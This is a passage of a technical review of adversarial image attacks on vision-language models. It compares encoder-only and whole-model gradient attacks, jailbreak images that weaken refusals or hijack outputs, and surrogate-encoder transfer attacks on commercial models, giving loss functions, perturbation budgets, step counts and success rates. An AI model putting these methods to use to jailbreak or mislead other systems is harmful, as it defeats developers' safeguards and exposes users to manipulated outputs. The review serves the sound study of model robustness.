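*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) reports time and memory measurements for a whole-model jailbreak. Guan and colleagues reran an attack by Qi and colleagues, which uses PGD to make a small collection of harmful texts more probable. Each run took 5,000 steps on one 80 GB A100. They also measured memory for their own attack, which uses only forward passes, so the difference between the two figures is roughly the memory that gradients add.

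| Model attacked | Run time | Time per step | Memory with gradients | Memory, forward passes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9 hours | 6.5 s | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaVA | 6 hours | 4.3 s | 62 GB | 30 GB |
| InstructBLIP | 3 hours | 2.2 s | 38 GB | 29 GB |

LLaVA, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all have language models with 13 billion parameters, whose weights take 26 GB at 16-bit precision. The forward-only memory figures for LLaVA and InstructBLIP are consistent with this. MiniGPT-4's 16 GB is too little for 16-bit weights, so it probably ran at 8 bits, which may also be why its steps were the slowest.

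Computing gradients added 32 GB of memory for LLaVA but only 9 GB for InstructBLIP, probably because their connectors produce different numbers of image tokens. LLaVA passes on one token per patch, while InstructBLIP condenses the image into 32 tokens, so it has fewer activations to store. The size of the language model alone is therefore a poor guide to how much memory an attack needs.

A jailbreak image can take hours to compute, but one image is supposed to work with many different requests, so the attacker only has to make it once. An attack on captions normally has to be run again for each photograph. CroPA took over seven minutes per image, but judging by the runs described below, a plain 100-step attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes well under a minute.

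### Taking gradients from the encoder only

If most of the compute goes to the language model, an attacker can avoid most of it by attacking the vision encoder alone. The attacker then needs only the encoder's weights, and in many open VLMs the encoder is a public copy of CLIP. The loss has to be computed from the encoder's output instead of the model's answer.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, a paper published at the ICLR 2026 conference, used a very simple loss. Let E(x) be the vectors that the encoder produces for the patches of picture x. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes the new vectors as unlike the old ones as possible:

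minimise cos(E(x + δ), E(x)), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. At δ = 0 the cosine is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and PGD would never change the picture. The attack therefore has to start from a slightly altered picture. The rest is ordinary PGD and needs no correct answer, prompt or target text.

The choice of which vectors to target matters a lot. Besides the patch vectors, CLIP produces a class token, a single vector that summarises the picture and that CLIP compares with captions. Earlier encoder attacks targeted the class token, but LLaVA discards it and passes only the patch vectors to its language model, so these attacks affect the answer indirectly.

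Mei and colleagues compared the options on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255. They scored captions of COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The clean score was 115.5. It fell to 25.5 when they attacked the class token, 10.5 when they attacked the class token and patches together, and 7.1 when they attacked only the patches. The measure of difference mattered even more, as the score fell only to 39.6 when they used Euclidean distance instead of the cosine. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance can grow through large changes in a few dimensions that the connector hardly uses, whereas the cosine captures a change in overall direction.

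They also offer a mathematical argument for leaving out the language model. If the connector multiplies the patch vectors by a matrix W, and Δz is the change in those vectors, then

‖Δz · W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δz‖

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can shrink a vector. As long as it is above zero, a change in the encoder's output can't vanish in the connector. Mei and colleagues measured about 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

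The inequality supports the method less than it appears to, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. The inequality covers a single matrix, but LLaVA-1.5's connector is a two-layer network. A connector that condenses 256 patches into 32 tokens can discard some changes completely. The inequality also concerns only the vectors that enter the language model, and the model may give the same answer for different vectors.

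### Hours saved and damage done

Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with two whole-model attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The second, which they call Ensemble, runs several such attacks on the same picture and keeps the most damaging result. They also included VT-Attack, an older encoder attack that uses text as well. Flickr30k is a second set of captioned photographs, and TextVQA asks questions about writing in pictures. The figures below are for a budget of 4/255, and the hours are for the full dataset on one 48 GB A6000. Lower scores mean more damage.

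| Attack | Gradients from | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 (25.5 h) | 9.5 (5.2 h) | 8.1 (22.7 h) |
| Ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 (41.9 h) | 1.2 (14.3 h) | 0.0 (37.8 h) |
| VEAttack, 100 steps | Encoder | 7.1 (8.5 h) | 6.3 (1.7 h) | 10.1 (6.7 h) |
| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | Encoder | 12.2 (65.0 h) | 12.3 (13.3 h) | 10.0 (64.8 h) |

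VEAttack took about a third of APGD's time on all three datasets. It damaged captions more than APGD did and answers about text slightly less. Ensemble did the most damage on every dataset but took five to eight times as long as VEAttack. Attacking only the encoder doesn't always save time. VT-Attack used ten times as many steps as VEAttack and was slower than APGD on all three datasets and slower than Ensemble on two of them.

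The paper's main claim is that VEAttack runs eight times as fast as Ensemble. That figure comes from a version of VEAttack with half as many steps and twice the budget, which took 5.3 hours on COCO. At equal budgets, VEAttack is about five times as fast on COCO. Mei and colleagues estimated the whole-model times from a subset of the pictures, so small differences between these ratios mean little.

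By the formula above, a step through LLaVA-1.5's encoder should take about 27 times less arithmetic than a step through the whole model, yet the measured saving over APGD is only threefold. The main reason is probably that a small encoder working on one picture at a time leaves most of a large GPU idle. If so, attacking many pictures at once would bring the saving closer to 27-fold. Time that doesn't depend on the attack, such as generating the captions, explains only a little of the difference. Going from 100 steps to 50 saved 3.2 of the 8.5 hours, which suggests that only about two hours were fixed.

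The paper's operation counts don't settle the compute comparison. The paper lists 99.3 billion operations for one clean forward pass, which would cover only seven tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model at two operations per parameter per token. It also lists the same total for 50 steps of VEAttack as for 100.

In a more controlled comparison, Mei and colleagues extended the encoder attack to the language model, pushing its internal vectors away from their clean values too. This lengthened the COCO run from 52 minutes to 3 hours and 11 minutes. If the run used the study's usual 500 pictures, that is about 6 seconds per picture without the language model and 23 seconds with it. The extra computation barely improved the attack. With the language model included, the COCO score was 7.3 instead of 7.1, and the Flickr30k score was 5.4 instead of 6.3. The test shows that gradients from the language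 model add little when the aim is just to disturb internal vectors. The loss contained no correct or target answer, so the test doesn't rule out that these gradients are useful for other aims.

Attacking the vision encoder alone saves more compute when one image has to work for several tasks. An APGD image optimised to produce bad captions reduced accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, only from 74.5% to 45.9%. Optimising for those questions instead reduced accuracy to 25.3% but left the caption score at 58.5. A whole-model attacker who wants both effects in full has to run the attack twice or put both tasks into the loss. VEAttack, using the same image for both tasks, reduced the caption score to 7.1 and VQAv2 accuracy to 38.4%.

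VEAttack also needs few steps and little memory. With ten steps, it still reduced performance by 84.4%. In a separate test on matching pictures with captions, Mei and colleagues measured its memory use at 3.13 GB, compared with 9 to 10 GB for SGA and DRA, two established attacks on that task.

### Refinements, and attacks with a chosen target

VEAttack treats all patches alike, although some of them hardly affect the answer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests whether the patches whose vectors change most under an encoder attack are also the ones that matter most for CLIP's match between picture and text. The rank correlation between the two was 0.05 for VT-Attack, hardly better than chance, and 0.60 for an attack designed to concentrate on the important patches.

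Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, built a similar idea into VEAttack's loss. If vⱼ is the clean vector of patch j and v′ⱼ the altered one, the attack maximises

Σⱼ wⱼ · [−cos(vⱼ, v′ⱼ) + cos(v′ⱼ, pⱼ)]

The weight wⱼ is larger for patches that the class token attends to more. The attack recalculates the weights after 50 of its 150 steps, because the encoder's attention shifts as the picture changes. The new term pulls the vectors towards a prototype p. To get the prototypes, Mei and colleagues encoded 3,000 photographs, sorted them into 20 groups and averaged each group. The attack uses the prototype that least resembles the clean picture. They found that without a prototype to steer it, the attack concentrates on a few patches and may change one feature of the scene while leaving others intact.

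On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PA-Attack reduced scores by an average of 79.0% over five benchmarks at 4/255, against 71.2% for VEAttack. The gap was wider at 2/255, with 77.1% against 65.2%. Some of PA-Attack's advantage comes from its 50 extra steps. When both losses had 150 steps at 4/255, the reduction was 96.5% against 94.8% on COCO and 86.3% against 77.9% on TextVQA. The refinement seems to help mostly with questions, where the attacker doesn't know which detail will matter. Prototypes made from scanned documents worked almost as well as those made from photographs, so the prototypes don't have to come from similar pictures.

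Another variant, *QAVA* (2025), alters the picture to change the connector's output, on the argument that this should mislead the model whatever the question. The attacker then also needs the connector's weights, which are less often public than the encoder's when a company has trained its own VLM. In a test by Mei and colleagues for the VEAttack paper, QAVA reduced the COCO caption score only from 115.5 to 79.9. The comparison may be unfair to QAVA, which is designed to spoil answers to questions rather than captions.

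These attacks make the model answer wrongly but don't control what it says. *Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* (Liu, Cai et al., ICML 2026) presents an attack that aims for a chosen target with access to only the vision encoder. The attacker describes the target in words instead of supplying a target picture. Since CLIP gives pictures and their captions similar vectors, the attack can move the picture's vector toward the description's.

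A single target sentence is narrow, so the attack broadens it in two ways. First, it applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to the vectors of the target text. It then projects the picture's overall vector onto the space those directions span and aligns it there. Second, to capture details, it uses a language model to expand the target into several longer descriptions. It matches the patch vectors to these through optimal transport, a method that finds the pairing between two sets with the least total mismatch. Liu, Cai and colleagues report better results than earlier methods and, with some additions, good transfer to other VLMs that use CLIP.

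### Where the shortcut fails

The attacker may need the victim's actual encoder rather than a related one. In the VEAttack paper, images optimised on the public CLIP at 8/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO score from 115.5 to 3.7. On the same images, two versions of LLaVA with retrained CLIP encoders, TeCoA and FARE, scored 92.2 and 100.4, close to their scores on clean images (88.3 and 102.4).

This is an extreme case, because the developers of TeCoA and FARE had trained them to resist adversarial images. Ordinary fine-tuning may leave the encoder closer to the public copy. An attacker who suspects retraining can also optimise images on TeCoA. Such images reduced the score to between 22 and 25 on all three versions, so the attacker did not need to know which one the victim used. They did less damage to the public CLIP than images made for it.

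Attacks made for one encoder transfer less well to encoders from other model families. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, images made for CLIP ViT-L/14 reduced the captioning score of mPLUG-Owl2 only from 132.3 to 124.9 and that of Qwen-VL from 138.5 to 131.2. When Mei and colleagues took gradients from those models' own encoders instead, the scores fell to 9.1 and 19.3. The first images therefore had little effect because they were made for a different network, not because these encoders were especially robust. Attackers who can't get the encoder have to use transfer attacks on several surrogates, which take more compute and usually need a larger perturbation budget.

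Newer models seem more resistant, even when the attacker has the right encoder. PA-Attack used the encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 300 steps. It reduced scores by 38.0% on average, about half the reduction it achieved on LLaVA-1.5-7B using half the budget and half the steps. Different benchmarks account for some of this gap. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 57.0% on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, and its score fell from 35.5 to 9.8 on an object location test that can't be done by guessing.

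Encoder attacks are generally limited by the language model's ability to guess. They hide or scramble what the picture shows, but leave the model's general knowledge intact. Mei and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a zebra, which a model can answer without seeing the zebra. VEAttack reduced caption scores by 94.5% on average over three VLMs, but VQAv2 accuracy by only 45.2%. Many VQAv2 questions have a yes-or-no answer, which is easy to guess. A whole-model attack can do better on this benchmark because its loss contains the right answer, so it can push the model away from that answer. This is probably why APGD lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 25.3%, while VEAttack lowered it only to 38.4%.

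The encoder's gradient is also of little use when the attacker wants particular words or behaviour. The attacker can't tell from the encoder's output which picture would make the language model write something it would otherwise refuse to. This fits the finding that Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks failed to transfer between VLMs with the same encoder. In the traffic light example, an attacker with only the SigLIP encoder could move the picture's vectors towards those of a green light and might well get "go", but NVIDIA needed the gradient from Gemma 2 to get "eject".

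## How often whole-model gradient attacks succeed, and whether they carry over

Whole-model attacks almost always succeed on the model that supplies the gradients, at least among the older open models that researchers have tested most. The resulting images rarely work on other models.

### The experiments of 2023

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) were concerned about harm to honest users who see a doctored picture online, so they kept the changes very small. They attacked OpenFlamingo, a 9-billion-parameter VLM, using APGD with perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255.

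The untargeted attack, with 500 steps at 1/255, reduced the caption score on COCO from 84.0 to 9.6. At 4/255 the score fell to 1.7, below the 3.0 that Schlarmann and Hein got by shuffling the correct captions among the pictures. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge and are hard to guess, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255.

Making the model write a chosen text takes far more steps. Schlarmann and Hein tested both kinds of attack on 100 pictures at 1/255 and counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output contained the exact target.

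| Steps | Caption score, untargeted attack | Success rate, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

Attacks also succeed less often when the target text is longer. With 500 steps, a four-word request to reset a password succeeded 51.7% of the time at 1/255 and every time at 4/255. For an eight-word false claim about vaccination, the rates were 4.0% and 83.8%. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps in this test because of limited compute, so an attacker who ran more steps would probably succeed more often.

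The image attacks by Carlini and colleagues produced toxic words every time and needed at most 500 steps. The average distance between the starting and finished images, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images are 224 pixels wide, a typical pixel value changed by 0.6 to 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. Two versions of MiniGPT-4, one of them trained on human feedback to behave well, needed almost the same change (2.7 against 2.5). However, the success test was lenient, since the toxic word only had to appear somewhere in the answer.

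In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for images that would work whatever the user typed. They attacked a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They tried to make the model write a fixed text, send the user's conversation to the attacker through an email command, comply with harmful requests, or treat a false statement as true. For most of these attacks, they optimised the image over a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions. All four attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. The fixed-text attack was tested on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation and reached 100% under some conditions, even though one wrong character counted as a failure. Under the tightest limit on pixel changes, though, they found no image that worked.

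The false-statement attack needed a different target. Suppose p is a written instruction to believe the statement, q is the user's question, x is an ordinary picture and M gives the model's output. The attacker then looks for an image x′ with

M(x′, q) ≈ M(x, p + q) for every question q

Most questions have nothing to do with the false statement, so the model writes the same answer whether or not the prompt includes it, and the answers give the attack no training signal. Bailey and colleagues therefore matched the probabilities the model assigns to all possible tokens, which shift a little even when the answer stays the same.

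Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimised a single image on a small collection of harmful texts to weaken refusals in general. The image also weakened refusals of other harmful requests. According to Schlarmann and Hein, this took perturbation limits of 16/255 or more, much larger than those for false captions.

### Newer measurements on old models

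Success rates for chosen captions have remained high in later work. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks on LLaVA succeeded nearly every time with the standard CLIP encoder, and mostly succeeded at 8/255 with the more robust FARE encoder.

*JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025), a study from Florida International University (FIU), measured the single-image jailbreak. It compared a PGD attack of the same kind as Qi and colleagues' with its own method, also called JaiLIP. The JaiLIP method penalizes the average squared change instead of setting a fixed limit for each pixel value, so a few values can change a lot if most change little. Mia and Amini attacked versions of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 that use Vicuna-13B as their language model, with 5,000 steps per attack. They then gave the models prompts from a dataset for measuring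 toxic text and counted the outputs that an automatic classifier flagged for any kind of toxicity. The last column below gives the structural similarity between the original picture and the one made for BLIP-2, where 1 means identical.

| Attack | Toxic outputs, BLIP-2 | Toxic outputs, MiniGPT-4 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 28.0% | 1 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 62.8% | 48.5% | 0.60 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 64.0% | 57.1% | 0.31 |
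| PGD, 64/255 | 61.5% | 54.2% | 0.13 |
| JaiLIP | 69.2% | 66.4% | 0.47 |

Mia and Amini's own measurements don't support their claim that JaiLIP's changes are imperceptible. By structural similarity, the JaiLIP image falls between PGD at 16/255 and PGD at 32/255, and by a second measure, LPIPS, it is close to PGD at 32/255. People can often spot changes at 16/255. Larger PGD budgets didn't help much, and going from 32/255 to 64/255 slightly lowered toxicity on both models, so the limit on pixel changes was probably not what held PGD back.

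In a second test, Mia and Amini optimised images to get bad advice about road traffic, asked 150 questions, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 30.0% to 75.3% on BLIP-2 and from 46.7% to 84.7% on MiniGPT-4. The university's own article, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), reports that harmful responses "nearly doubled" and presents the attack as a risk for small businesses that use small AI models.

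BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are poor stand-ins for models trained to refuse. Both came out in 2023, and Schaeffer and colleagues list them as having had no safety training. Roughly 30% of their outputs in the toxicity test were toxic even without an attack. There is much less evidence about whole-model attacks on current open models such as Qwen3-VL. Encoder attacks do less damage to newer models than to LLaVA-1.5, so the near-total success rates of 2023 may no longer apply.

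### Why the attacked model gives way

Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke each of 30 open VLMs individually in fewer than 500 gradient steps. Models whose language model had safety training took no more steps than the rest. Optimizing one image to jailbreak eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as optimizing an image for one. Images that jailbreak a given model therefore seem to be plentiful, and an attacker with access to its gradients can find one quickly.

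As with classifiers, tiny changes add up across the image, and the attacker only has to control the beginning of a harmful answer. Safety training may also be weaker in a VLM than in the language model it came from. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data, including the training that turns a language model into a VLM, can undo some of the safety training.

The attack gets harder when the model's input differs from the one the attacker optimised for. An image made for one prompt often fails with another, which is why Bailey and colleagues used thousands of instructions. Image processing can also make the attack fail, especially at small budgets. At 1/255, each pixel value in an ordinary image file can only stay the same or move one step up or down, and saving the image as a JPEG can easily change values by more than that. The success rates at 1/255 therefore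 apply better to images that reach the model unaltered than to images that have passed through a social network.

In *FORCE* (CVPR 2026), Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) measured how small a change stops a jailbreak image from working. They optimised images on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbation budget of 32/255, then shifted the pixels in the direction that hurt the attack most. A shift of 0.03 (about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1) was enough to stop the jailbreak, as was a change of 0.0002 to the model's weights. Even light fine-tuning can change some weights by more than that, which suggests the images would transfer poorly to another model.

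### Which jailbreak images transferred

Schaeffer and colleagues studied what makes a jailbreak image carry over. They mainly used Prismatic, a family of VLMs that combine various vision encoders and language models, and trained 18 more VLMs with newer language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma. They started each image from random noise or a photograph and used three sets of harmful requests and answers, the largest with 48,000 training pairs. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a hundred times as long as it took to jailbreak the attacked model. They don't mention a pixel budget.

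The percentages below are the judge model's average ratings, not shares of successful attempts.

| Image optimised on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One VLM | VLMs with other components or training | Little or no effect |
| Eight different VLMs | VLMs outside the group | No effect |
| One VLM | Three copies with additional training data | Rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| VLM trained in one stage | Copy trained in two stages | No effect |
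| VLM after one pass through its training data | Same VLM after three passes | About 40%, against 30% with no attack |
| Eight near-copies | Another near-copy | Close to the maximum, except on the two-stage copy |

In the tests with near-copies, the rating on the attacked model was about 87.5%. The images also worked on that model for requests that Schaeffer and colleagues had kept out of the optimisation, so overfitting to a few requests doesn't explain why the images failed on other models.

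The two-stage copy is the most informative case. It starts with the same encoder, language model and untrained connector as the one-stage version. One-stage training trains the connector and language model together from the start, while two-stage training first trains the connector alone. This difference was enough to prevent attacks from transferring, even from a group of eight near-copies. An attacker who has the right encoder and language model can therefore still fail because of the connector.

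Ensembles help if their members are similar enough to the target model. Except for the two-stage copy, transfer improved as the ensemble grew from one near-copy to two and then eight. Outsiders don't have eight near-copies of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5. But a company that lightly fine-tunes a public VLM may be vulnerable, since anyone can download the original and any other published versions.

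Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the compute to try more sophisticated attacks, and they accept that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings. They don't claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible.

### Claims of better transfer

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, had already reported that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also worked on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and other models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this result. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and gave no figures for unaltered images. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues' own VLMs scored with no attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the prompt from one of the published examples without any image, it wrote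 almost the same harmful answer.

Lin and colleagues make a more careful case with FORCE, a method that changes PGD in two ways to make the image depend less on peculiarities of the attacked model. It favours images that keep working when the vectors in the model's early layers shift, and it weakens fine pixel detail that the attack relies on too much. They optimised images on LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested them on eight other models, with either one image per request or up to 100. These are the success rates on a set of 100 harmful requests.

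| Model | PGD, up to 100 images | FORCE, up to 100 images | PGD, one image | FORCE, one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 61% | 69% | 26% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP | 84% | 92% | 53% | 55% |
| Idefics3 | 53% | 64% | 36% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 11% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
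| GPT-5 | 1% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The results for LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP and Idefics3 seem to contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Plain PGD already achieves most of the new method's success rate, so the new method can't be the main reason for the difference. The main reason is probably the test conditions.

One of those conditions is the number of tries. If a model had a 1% chance of complying with a harmful request on each independent try, it would have a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The single-image columns are a fairer comparison, and their rates are much lower.

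Even those rates are hard to interpret without a baseline, and the main comparison of FORCE and PGD doesn't include results for an unaltered picture. The 26% for LLaVA-1.6 is about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their VLMs without an attack, though the requests and the judge were different. InstructBLIP, like BLIP-2, had no safety training and may have answered many of the requests without an attack. Lin and colleagues also relied partly on the HarmBench classifier to decide which answers were harmful. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried it and dropped it because it often disagreed with their own judgement.

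Still, the images probably have some effect on these three models. A tendency to comply regardless of the image would help PGD and FORCE equally, but FORCE did better. On a larger set of 520 requests, FORCE raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 35.2% to 43.8%, a difference of 45 requests that is hard to attribute to chance.

The evidence for commercial models is much weaker. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70%, but with 100 requests, going from 1% to 2% means one more harmful answer. The highest rate on a commercial model was 19%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a third set of requests. For that set, the attack started from pictures that already matched the harmful request, so the pictures' content may explain some of the effect. The published examples are also mild. One is general harm-reduction advice about cannabis from GPT-5, and another is an overview of common network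 attacks from Gemini, framed as help for defenders. Both models might well have given these answers with an ordinary picture.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL to architecture. They classify both as "early-fusion" models, which turn images and text into one shared set of tokens, and the other open models as "adapter-based". This classification is doubtful because Qwen2.5-VL has a separate vision encoder and a connector, much like LLaVA, and Llama 3.2 Vision feeds image vectors into its language model through extra layers. Better safety training is at least as plausible an explanation for the low rates.

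FORCE therefore qualifies the earlier finding more than it overturns it. Some images transfer to lightly defended open models, especially when the attacker has many tries, and almost none transfer to well-defended ones. Lin and colleagues also tried optimising on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP together, but this didn't reliably improve transfer, which agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues.

### Why chosen words transfer worse than changed content

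Attacks that change what a model seems to see can work even on commercial models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Jailbreak images mostly fail on such models, and researchers have proposed several reasons why.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may fail to transfer because there are so many possible images. At their resolution, that number has almost two million digits, while the number of options in a well-known text attack that did transfer has only about a hundred digits. With so many images that jailbreak one model, nothing steers the optimiser towards one that also works on others. This is consistent with how easy it is to jailbreak eight models at once. But the number of options can't be the whole explanation, because it is also huge for attacks on image content. Even at 16/255, the number of ways to alter a 224-pixel image has more than 200,000 digits.

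Lin and colleagues mixed the internal vectors of a jailbreak image with those of a normal picture, one layer at a time. In layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, near the output, the jailbreak still worked when 40% of the mix came from the normal picture. In layer 11, it worked only when the normal picture's share was below 10%. They also removed coarse or fine detail from the images. After about 200 optimisation steps, the attack depended mainly on coarse structure, but by step 750, removing a single band of fine detail was enough to break it. The longer the optimisation runs, the more the attack seems to rely on details that only the attacked model responds to.

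FORCE corrects both tendencies, so its results test this explanation. On Idefics3, correcting only for early layers raised the success rate from 53% to 55%, correcting only for fine detail raised it to 59%, and correcting for both raised it to 64%. These are small gains on 100 requests. If early layers and fine detail were the main obstacle, correcting for them should have helped more, particularly on Qwen2.5-VL and the commercial models.

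The failed transfer to the two-stage copy suggests that the connector is responsible instead. This fits Gupta and colleagues' argument that an image acts like a change to a model's internal vectors. If they are right, text attacks should transfer better. Lin and colleagues' comparison of FORCE with an optimised text attack provides only mixed support for this. The text did better than FORCE on LLaVA-1.6 and on Llama 3.2 Vision (13% against 2%), but worse on InstructBLIP, Idefics3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The LLaVA-1.6 result is weak evidence about transfer, because they had optimised the text on the Mistral model that version of LLaVA was built from.

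Refusal training is probably not the main reason jailbreak images transfer badly, because images with harmless target outputs transfer badly too. Luo and colleagues' CroPA images, which made a model answer "unknown", had almost no effect on models with a different architecture. Bailey and colleagues made single images that controlled two VLMs but, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, couldn't show that the images transferred to other models. Like jailbreaks, these images force a particular language model to write particular words, whereas an attack that aims for a false description leaves the wording open and only needs the victim model to recognise the same content.

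The two kinds of attack also differ in method, however, which confounds the comparison. Attacks on image content usually take gradients from several encoders and optimise over many random crops, while most jailbreak attacks use plain PGD on one whole model. Researchers could separate the effects of goal and method by running a whole-model attack with a false description as its target, then checking whether other models describe the same false content in their own words. If they did, the choice of goal would matter more than the source of the gradients.

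## Transfer attacks through surrogate vision encoders

Transfer attacks also use gradients, mostly in the same small, clipped steps as PGD, but they compute them on small open encoders such as CLIP instead of on the target model. An attacker can therefore use one graphics card to make an adversarial image for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, without having either model's weights.

Researchers mainly use these attacks to make a model misidentify what an image shows, as in the earlier example where the victim model describes a harbour photograph as a child eating cake.

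### The shared objective

Let x be the harbour photograph, x_target the picture of the child, δ the perturbation and E₁ to E_M the surrogate encoders. Shahgir and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_target)), with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

Here sim measures how similar two vectors are, usually by their cosine. At each step, the attacker runs the altered harbour picture through every encoder, compares the resulting vectors with those of the cake picture, and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the average similarity. The attack doesn't need a language model, a prompt or a target sentence.

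The formula doesn't include the victim model, so the attack works only if the same pixel changes also move the harbour picture towards the cake picture in the victim's encoder. That is plausible because developers train encoders on overlapping collections of web pictures, and any useful encoder has to represent pictures of children eating in similar ways.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured this similarity between open models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They ran the same 1,000 photographs through two networks and compared which photographs each network treats as alike. If X and Y hold the two networks' vectors, with one row per photograph and the average subtracted, then

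CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two patterns are identical apart from rotation and scale. Some late layers of CLIP-G/14, a large CLIP encoder, resembled the encoder of InternVL3.5 more closely than the final layers did. InternVL has its own encoder, so this is better evidence for shared representations than a match with LLaVA, which uses CLIP. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement on Claude or GPT, and Nie and colleagues themselves note that a high score doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer.

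The same objective also explains why many images fail to transfer. The optimiser can adjust 150,528 values, which gives it many ways to raise the similarity, and it is steered towards those that work fastest on the surrogates. Many of these rely on peculiarities of the surrogates that the victim model doesn't share. For example, Mei and colleagues' images optimised on CLIP ViT-L/14 barely affected mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL.

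### From one embedding to whole bands of layers

Most of the progress since 2023 has come from making the image depend less on such quirks. Two studies from 2026 tested the main attacks on commercial models. Nie and colleagues introduced O-Attack in one, and Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced PRAF-Attack in the other, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Both studies used a budget of 16/255, 300 steps and 1,000 image pairs, and counted a caption-similarity score above 0.5 as a success. Shahgir and colleagues compared three of the attacks on six open models, using the same three encoders for each.

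The table gives average success rates. Those for Wang and colleagues are rounded averages of the rates they report for each model.

| Attack | Main idea | Ten commercial models, Nie and colleagues | Six commercial models, Wang and colleagues | Six open models, Shahgir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA | One encoder, image and text | 0.6% | 0% | – |
| M-Attack | Random crops | 36.2% | 43% | – |
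| FOA-Attack | Patches | 44.0% | 48% | – |
| M-Attack-V2 | Ten crops per step | 65.5% | 60% | 50.5% |
| MPCAttack | Encoders trained in different ways | 64.6% | 67% | 48.5% |
| PRAF-Attack | Intermediate layers | – | 75% | 61.6% |
| O-Attack | Late image and text layers | 77.1% | – | – |

Each team found its own attack to be the best, as is usual in this literature. The rates for the older attacks are more trustworthy because the two teams roughly agree on them, although FOA-Attack's lead author, Xiaojun Jia, also worked on PRAF-Attack.

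The simplest approach matches a single vector. In the first stage of AttackVLM, which Yunqing Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attack moves the altered picture's embedding towards that of a target picture or text. COA (Chain of Attack), from 2025, refines this with updated captions but still uses one small CLIP encoder, and it almost never works on current models. Using only one encoder can't be the only reason, since O-Attack also used one and reached a 60.0% success rate on six commercial models.

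Optimising an image against several encoders at once makes it harder for the attack to rely on the quirks of any one of them. Dong and colleagues did this in 2023 against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and showed that images optimised on open models could mislead a commercial one.

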